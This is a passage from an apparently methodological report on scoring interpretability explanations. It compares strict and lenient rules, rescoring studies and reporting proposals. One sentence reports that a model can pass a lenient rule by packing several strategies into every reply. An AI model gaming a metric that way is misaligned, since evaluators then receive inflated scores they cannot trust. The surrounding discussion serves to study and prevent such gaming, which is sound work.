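Reference answers can also be wrong or unfair, and then a strict rule penalises the better answer. Zhang and colleagues found that 124 of their questions had the reference answer "connectedTo", a term from the flowcharts' source files that need not appear in the picture. The model answered 123 of these correctly when it received the source structure, and none when it received the picture. Excluding these questions lowers accuracy with the source structure from 87.1% to 84.6% and raises accuracy with the picture from about 28% to about 34%.

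Joint scores give little guidance to someone improving an explainer. If an early version gets each of three fields right 30% of the time, independently, it gets all three right in 2.7% of cases. Raising its accuracy on signs to 40% adds 10 points to the sign score but increases the joint score only to 3.6%, a change too small to detect on 100 items. Training and search therefore need a separate score for each field, with no partial credit for reversed signs.

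Noise affects strict scores more than lenient ones. If a judge wrongly rejects each correct field 5% of the time, an explanation with all three fields correct passes only 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. DAME's exact ranking has the same weakness, because one mistake by the scorer loses all credit for the question. Evaluators can estimate this loss by including explanations they know are correct.

Strict scoring by hand can take too long to apply to every explanation. If a person needs two minutes per field, marking three fields takes 1,000 hours for 10,000 explanations and 20 hours for a random sample of 200. A sensible compromise is often to give every explanation a quick lenient score and score a random sample strictly, as long as the safety claim is based on the strict scores.

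If it is unclear whether a lenient or a strict rule is fairer, an evaluator can publish results for both. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scores whether a model's reply suits how much the model knows about the user's preferences. When those preferences were well established, 90.0% of replies passed a lenient rule that accepted any reply containing a suitable strategy, but 39.5% passed a strict rule that also rejected replies containing an unsuitable one. The paper treats the lenient figure as an upper bound because a model can score well under that rule by combining several strategies in every reply.

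### Scoring the same outputs twice

Evaluators can see how much a conclusion depends on the scoring rule by rescoring existing outputs under a second rule, usually without new model runs. Two studies from outside interpretability show how to do this and what it can reveal.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model a flowchart: the picture, a text version that a model had extracted from the picture, and the correct structure from the source file. Some questions asked for a set of boxes, such as all those that directly follow box D. The main scoring rule required the exact set, but they later rescored these questions with two rules that give credit for partly correct answers. The first was F1, which balances missing boxes against wrongly included ones. The second gave full marks if at least half of the boxes appearing in the correct set, the model's set or both were shared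 by the two sets. If the correct set is A and B but the model answers only A, the exact rule gives 0, F1 gives 0.67 and the last rule gives 1.

Partial credit raised the scores but left the order unchanged, with the source structure first, the picture second and the extracted text third. The source structure was so far ahead that its first place was never in much doubt. The picture led the extracted text by only about five percentage points under the exact rule, so the fact that it stayed ahead is better evidence that the marking didn't create the result. The researchers labelled the rescoring as an addition made after the main analysis and left their original results in place.

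In Ye's study, the second scoring exposed errors. The benchmark's reference answers are secret, so Ye reconstructed them from earlier public submissions that the official grader had marked correct. Ye then submitted answers from two systems for official grading. One looked up documentation one rule at a time, and the other had the whole manual in its prompt.

For the first system, the two gradings agreed on 382 of 401 tasks. The other 19 answers all passed against the reconstructed references but failed the official grading. Their values were wrong, although the discrepancies looked like formatting differences. On hard tasks, the lenient grading added 5.7 percentage points to the first system's score and 3.0 to the second's, which exaggerated the first system's lead by 2.7 points. The official lead was 33.1 points, so the conclusion held, but the same bias could have produced a two-point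 lead between equally good systems.

Ye also found an easy way to locate such errors. On the hard tasks, 33 of the first system's accepted answers did not match the reference character for character, and all 19 errors were among them. An evaluator of explanations can do something similar by rereading only those that pass the lenient rule but fail the strict one. This will miss any error that passes both rules.

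### What to publish

Other people can rescore an evaluation only if they have the verdicts for each item. A complete record contains the explanation, the reference answer, the test item exactly as the judge saw it, each judge's verdict on each field, and the group the item belongs to. If one of these is missing, recovering it can take a lot of work. For example, Neuronpedia stores its scorers' verdicts but not which tokens the software had marked, so *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* had to work out which tokens were marked from the scoring code before it could test whether the marks gave away the answers.

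Several recent proposals would make reporting more consistent. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors to state whether a claim is causal and list the assumptions under which the evidence would establish it. For a circuit, one such assumption is that no other pathway produces the same effect. They also ask authors to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

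Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found no section on the assumptions behind causal claims. Five of the ten treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from those assumptions. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but it adds little evidence because its coders read only abstracts and basic details. Disclosing the assumptions would make causal claims easier to challenge, but it would not by itself reveal a sign error, since an author could list every assumption and still report only absolute effects.

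In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a paper at any time. They cite two studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism; a third later found that each was partly right. Their guidelines include testing on a random sample or the full dataset instead of chosen examples, reporting failures, and running the method on scrambled labels. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

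Van der Ben and colleagues offer a minimum reporting checklist for feature labels, and a stability check to run before attributing a difference in scores to a difference between autoencoders. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and finds that none meets all three standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes testing methods jointly on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people can understand the result. These five criteria don't list sign or role separately, so an evaluator who adopts the framework should add both.
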